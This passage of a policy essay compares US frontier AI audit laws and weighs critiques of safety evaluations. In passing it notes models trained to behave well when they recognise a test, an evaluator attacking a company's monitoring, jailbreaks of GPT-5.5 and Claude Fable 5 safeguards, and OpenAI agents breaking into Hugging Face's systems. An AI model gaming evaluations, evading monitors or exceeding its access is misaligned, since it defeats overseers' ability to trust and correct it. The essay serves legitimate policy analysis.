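The auditor mainly checks whether the company has kept promises it wrote itself. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and risks from internal use, but it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" them. A company that promises to stop training if a model passes a particular test and a company that promises to consider the result could both receive a clean audit. As with the forensic DNA standard, even careful compliance may prove very little when the wording is vague.

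The audit still goes further than New York City's bias audits. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Companies must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require auditors to read documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

### Publication and penalties in Illinois

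Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary, even if the findings are bad. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, methods and any material failures to comply. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so anyone can look up a company and ask where its audit is. This was not possible in New York City, where nobody could tell which employers the hiring law covered.

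The redactions are a weaker point. A company can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the omission where possible. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Another section of the law exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

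A bad finding has no automatic consequence. The developer does not have to accept the auditor's recommendations, and the law does not let officials withdraw the model because of the audit. But failing to follow the framework is a violation, so an unfavourable report could help the attorney general bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of that revenue. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

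The law addresses the kind of publicity that followed HireVue's audit. It bars a large developer from making a materially misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that quoted one favourable sentence from a critical audit would risk a penalty.

### California, New York and proposals elsewhere

Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Neither requires yearly independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The table draws on DLA Piper's comparison and the Illinois statute.

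| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The California and New York laws make it harder for a company to keep its safety promises private, but outsiders still mostly have to rely on what the company reports. California's whistleblower protections add another source of evidence, since an employee may know about a problem that the company never shows an auditor.

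Developers sell the same models everywhere, so a report published in Illinois will also inform people in other states. But Illinois has barred its cities from regulating frontier models, so Chicago could not add a stricter audit or prohibit a particular use of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this provision among the law's distinctive features.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit AI developers. This would address the complaint that nobody regulates the auditors, though developers would still hire them. Virginia has ordered officials to study a similar scheme.

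### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Amodei proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

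The power to block training would fill the largest gap in both the voluntary inspections and the Illinois law by letting someone outside the company act on a bad result before the model existed. Officials would still need a standard for deciding which training was too risky, and they would depend on evaluators for much of the evidence.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that a regulated company is shaping the rules to benefit itself, for instance by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and both it and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois would spare most small companies the cost, but not a new competitor that grew quickly.

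The proposals can be good even if they serve the companies' interests. If the government could stop Anthropic from training a model, the company could lose far more than it would spend on a yearly audit. The charge of audit-washing would be more persuasive if companies supported inspections but worked to weaken the government's power to act on the results, much as vendors and employers reportedly lobbied to narrow New York City's hiring law.

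## Does the critique of bias audits apply to safety evaluations?

The criticisms of bias audits also apply to safety evaluations, some more fully than others. Most of these criticisms concern software with one task, such as choosing which job applicants to interview, while safety evaluators ask what a general-purpose model might do, often in situations that have never arisen.

| Complaint | Carries over? | Main reason |
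|---|---|---|
| The test is too narrow | Fully | Testers examine a model apart from any particular use, and only for dangers they have thought of |
| There is no adequate standard | Fully, and more strongly | Bias auditors have the four-fifths rule, but nobody has agreed how much catastrophic risk is acceptable |
| The auditor is not independent | Partly | Some evaluators take no fee, but they need the developer's permission to do their work |
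| Nothing follows from a bad result | Partly | The US government restricted one model and delayed another in 2026, but it decided each case separately |
| A pass makes a disputed system acceptable | Partly | Companies cite tests when they release models, but legislatures have kept passing laws |

### Objections to the models and objections to the tests

Some critics object to the models themselves. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron, arguing that software becomes unsafe once it is too complex for anyone to understand what it should and should not do. Dobbe also criticised OpenAI's treatment of the workers who label its data and its secrecy about energy use, neither of which a test of a model's abilities would reveal.

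Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object instead to the conclusions that companies draw from tests. They value evaluations as proof that a model can do something and as shared evidence for governments. But they think nobody has a method, even in theory, for measuring what a model is inclined to do in a new situation. Inventing such a method, along with a reliable test of abilities, would resolve most of their objections but not most of Dobbe's.

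The two camps overlap. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) at the AI Now Institute, which had earlier argued for outright limits on some uses of AI, but their argument is mainly about engineering. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means using the vocabulary of safety engineering for weaker methods. They dismiss extinction by AI as speculation, while Barnett and Thiergart take it seriously, but both pairs conclude that current evaluations cannot show that a model is safe.

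### Testing a model without a use

Safety engineers assess a system for a particular job. Regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, and nobody certifies vehicles in general. A traditional safety case is likewise an argument that a system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined setting. By that standard, an army can learn very little from a model's score on general puzzles about whether the model can safely help choose targets.

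Bias auditors have had a milder version of this problem. ORCAA and the Northeastern team at least knew they were examining software for screening job applicants. A frontier model has even more uses than Facebook, and according to the AI Now Institute, ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

The objection is much stronger for mistakes than for deliberate misuse. Attackers choose the setting, so it makes sense to test whether a model will explain to anyone, anywhere, how to make a nerve agent. But how often a model makes mistakes, and how much harm they do, depend on the task.

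Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise what AI companies call red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful answers and then adjusting its safeguards. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring was closer to the original meaning, which suggests that evaluators can do the more demanding exercise when a company gives them access.

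Even a well-designed test covers only the dangers its designers imagined. Companies hope to see a mild version of a dangerous ability before the full version appears, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that the full version could appear at the same time as the mild one, or before the next scheduled test. An employer that discovers bias late can withdraw its hiring tool, although that doesn't help the applicants already rejected. But if a model works against its developer, the harm could begin during training, before the final tests.

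Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that auditors should examine the whole process, from data collection and company management to monitoring after release. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspecting the finished product cannot establish that it is safe. The audits that Illinois will require partly meet this standard, since they cover a developer's internal controls.

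### No agreed threshold

The four-fifths rule is crude, but it gives bias auditors a numerical threshold, and real hiring outcomes can later show whether an audit was misleading. Researchers checked pymetrics this way, but safety evaluators have no comparable records of the disasters they worry about.

Other dangerous industries have still set limits. The engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West write that Starr wanted technologists to estimate risks and democratic institutions to decide which to accept. They object that AI companies now do both. The companies' frameworks also make claims without numbers, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

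Safety engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The strictest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses. Demonstrating that by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. Engineers can run that many trials on a valve, but they can't realistically test a model against that many attempts to cause a pandemic. AI developers therefore could not simply adopt the nuclear industry's numbers, but a regulator could still set a limit on something measurable, such as how often trained attackers get past a model's filters.

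Manheim and colleagues argue that additional fixed standards would do harm, because standards for AI go out of date within a year or so and competing standards let everyone follow one and ignore the rest. They propose a permanent board that would set principles for audits and issue guidance as new problems appear, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accountants. Such a board might have helped in New York, where it could have ruled promptly on whether an auditor may use scores from a random number generator.

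*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body with more power over auditors. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The body could discipline bad auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Neither board could settle how many deaths are acceptable, which is a political question. Manheim and colleagues also want the industry to take an active part in setting standards, because companies resist rules that outsiders impose on them. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably see this as a way for the industry to choose its own limits. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that a board would not by itself prevent industry capture, but they expect its open work to make the lack of progress easier to see.

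Clear standards create a further difficulty for safety evaluations. A vendor that trains its hiring tool until selection rates are equal has done much of what a bias auditor wants, but a developer that trains its model to behave well whenever it recognises a test improves the score without reducing the danger. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that a developer who knows which cues an audit will probe can train against detection, so even publishing the method has a drawback. It also warns of "compliance theatre" if the developer alone defines the conditions that an audit is supposed to represent.

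### What evaluators depend on

The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the main evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, depend on the companies they test, because the companies decide who gets access, when and on what terms. It was written by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI. Insiders told the adviser that they would lose access if they criticised a developer in public. The essay also quotes METR's chief executive, who would not describe its work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight", partly because of nondisclosure agreements. METR has since published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning and kept its access, so an evaluator that depends on a company can sometimes criticise it in public.

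Many evaluators have also worked for AI companies, or leave to join them. One commenter on the essay replied that few people have the necessary expertise, and that financial regulators hire from Wall Street for the same reason. This explains the overlap, but the conflict of interest remains, because an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to judge the company leniently.

Manheim and colleagues suggest an easy partial remedy, which is to publish the confidentiality agreements that evaluators sign, so that readers know what the evaluators might have left out. The auditors of pymetrics likewise published their contract.

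Some safety evaluations depend more on access to a model's internal workings than a bias audit does. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model's internal workings, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when auditors measured the gap between two groups' results. Deeper access was decisive for detecting a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors needed a little access to the internal workings to detect lies by language models, but further access added little.

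The first two experiments used small models that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact results may not hold for commercial systems. But the experiments suggest that an outsider with plenty of data can do a respectable bias audit without the company's help, while an outsider looking for deception often needs that help.

Safety evaluations also give developers a reason to publicize alarming results, which bias audits do not. No company advertises that its hiring software discriminates, but a frightening ability is also impressive. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers have benefited from alarming findings and can promote them through what they put in their system cards. Sam Altman of OpenAI has made a similar accusation about Anthropic's Mythos, calling it "incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb and then offer to sell people a shelter.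 Altman runs a competitor, but the incentive is real, so developers who publish alarming results about a model's abilities are not always acting against their own interests.

### What follows from a bad result

New York's hiring law lets an employer publish a terrible impact ratio and keep using the tool. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, saw the same pattern in model releases. Leicht thought it did lasting damage, because each time a company releases a model despite alarming evaluation results, people get used to ignoring evaluators. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite the episode next time. Leicht wanted evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release, so that people could check later whether the warnings had been false alarms.

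The ControlAI adviser believed that external evaluators had never caused a model to be blocked, postponed or constrained before release. Events in June 2026 made the general complaint much less persuasive. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let the model search for security flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow but worked with the government on a system to block such attempts before restoring access on 1 July. Amazon is not an independent auditor, since it invests in Anthropic, but the finding did not have to come from one because other people can check whether a jailbreak works.

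Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners because the government had asked for time to assess them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Officials are evidently willing to act on a test result or wait for one, but they had no published standard for doing so, and both companies asked for a more predictable process.

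A serious incident can still have few legal consequences. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in to Hugging Face's systems, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. The outside investigators also had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

### Tests as a reason to release

OpenAI cited tests in this way when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Before the release, experts at AISI had taken six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. Blocking known jailbreaks is also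 weak evidence that the model would block ones testers have not found.

This resembles HireVue's use of its audit, except that AISI's unfavourable finding was public, so readers could compare it with the company's reassurance. AISI also states that its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as safe, but it cannot stop a company from drawing that conclusion from other tests.

One case shows that companies do this, but it doesn't show how often they do it or whether the tests changed the decision. The evidence that companies use evaluations to resist regulation is less direct. In 2022 Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that prescriptive regulation was premature, adding, "We support voluntary frameworks like we see at NIST." The AI Now Institute quotes this as an example of industry preferring rules without enforcement. But Crenshaw was praising a voluntary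 framework and cited no test results.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a related objection in 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer was planning federal AI legislation. She called audits "a fairly weak foundation" because under-resourced outsiders would have to police companies worth billions. But the fear that audits would replace laws looks less convincing now that California, New York and Illinois have all passed legislation. Those laws might have been stricter if legislators had never heard of evaluations, but that is hard to test.

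Some supporters of auditing openly want it to make AI more acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that credible audits would reassure buyers, investors and insurers, and give companies that pass an advantage over careless competitors that now make the same claims. This is a good argument if the audits are hard to pass. Otherwise, the careless competitors will pass too, and their customers will be more confident than before.

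### Whether weak evaluations are better than none

Defenders first reply, correctly, that without evaluations companies and governments would make these decisions blind. But a weak test can lead to a worse decision than no test if people overrate it. Suppose officials put the chance of a serious danger at 20% and will approve a model only if it is below 5%. If a test that detects half of such dangers finds nothing, the chance is still about 11%, so they should refuse. But if they wrongly believe the test detects 90%, they will put the chance below 5% and approve the model. Evaluators can prevent this mistake by stating how much their tests are likely to miss.

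Another reply is that evaluators build the skills and evidence that regulators will need. Commenters on the ControlAI essay argue that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist than to invent them. The adviser thinks evaluation work has drawn money and talent away from campaigning for such laws. The GPT-5.6 case supports the commenters' argument, because a request for time to assess a model would have been pointless if nobody knew how to assess it. Evaluators can also do both testing and politics. In April 2026, Transformer reported that AVERI, the organisation that led work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, had endorsed an Illinois bill to verify that companies follow their own safety policies.

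Evaluators can also point to problems they have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, revealed safety issues that developers fixed before release. Few of the bias audits in New York have produced a similar benefit.

Manheim and colleagues argue that if a company can keep correcting a model until it passes, nobody can fail the audit, and that auditors should report each failure even after the company has fixed it. Dobbe gives an extreme example from the food industry. The chief executive of the Peanut Corporation of America had staff retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until they got a negative result, and nine people died. Dobbe offers no evidence that OpenAI has done anything similar, and repairing a model is much better than retesting the same peanuts. But outsiders who see only the last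 test cannot tell whether the company repaired the model or just repeated the test until it passed.

### Who has to prove what

These replies do not answer the ControlAI adviser's complaint about the burden of proof. The adviser argues that experts have already warned of extinction, so developers should have to prove that their work will not cause it. Under the present system, developers may continue unless someone else shows that their work is dangerous.

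One commenter answers that new products usually start this way. American drug makers could once sell almost anything, and the government did not require them to prove that a drug was both safe and effective before selling it until 1962. That change required both a public outcry over a disaster and earlier, weaker rules to build on. The commenter hopes that evaluations will provide similar groundwork for regulating AI without a disaster.

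The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug company can run a clinical trial, while Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet produce comparable evidence about a powerful autonomous model. If they are right, a law that required proof of safety would for now in effect ban such models. The adviser wants a ban on superintelligence anyway. The commenter would sympathise with a pause but thinks it has little chance, and would rather prepare for regulation that might pass. Both accept that the tests cannot prove a model safe, so they disagree mostly about politics.
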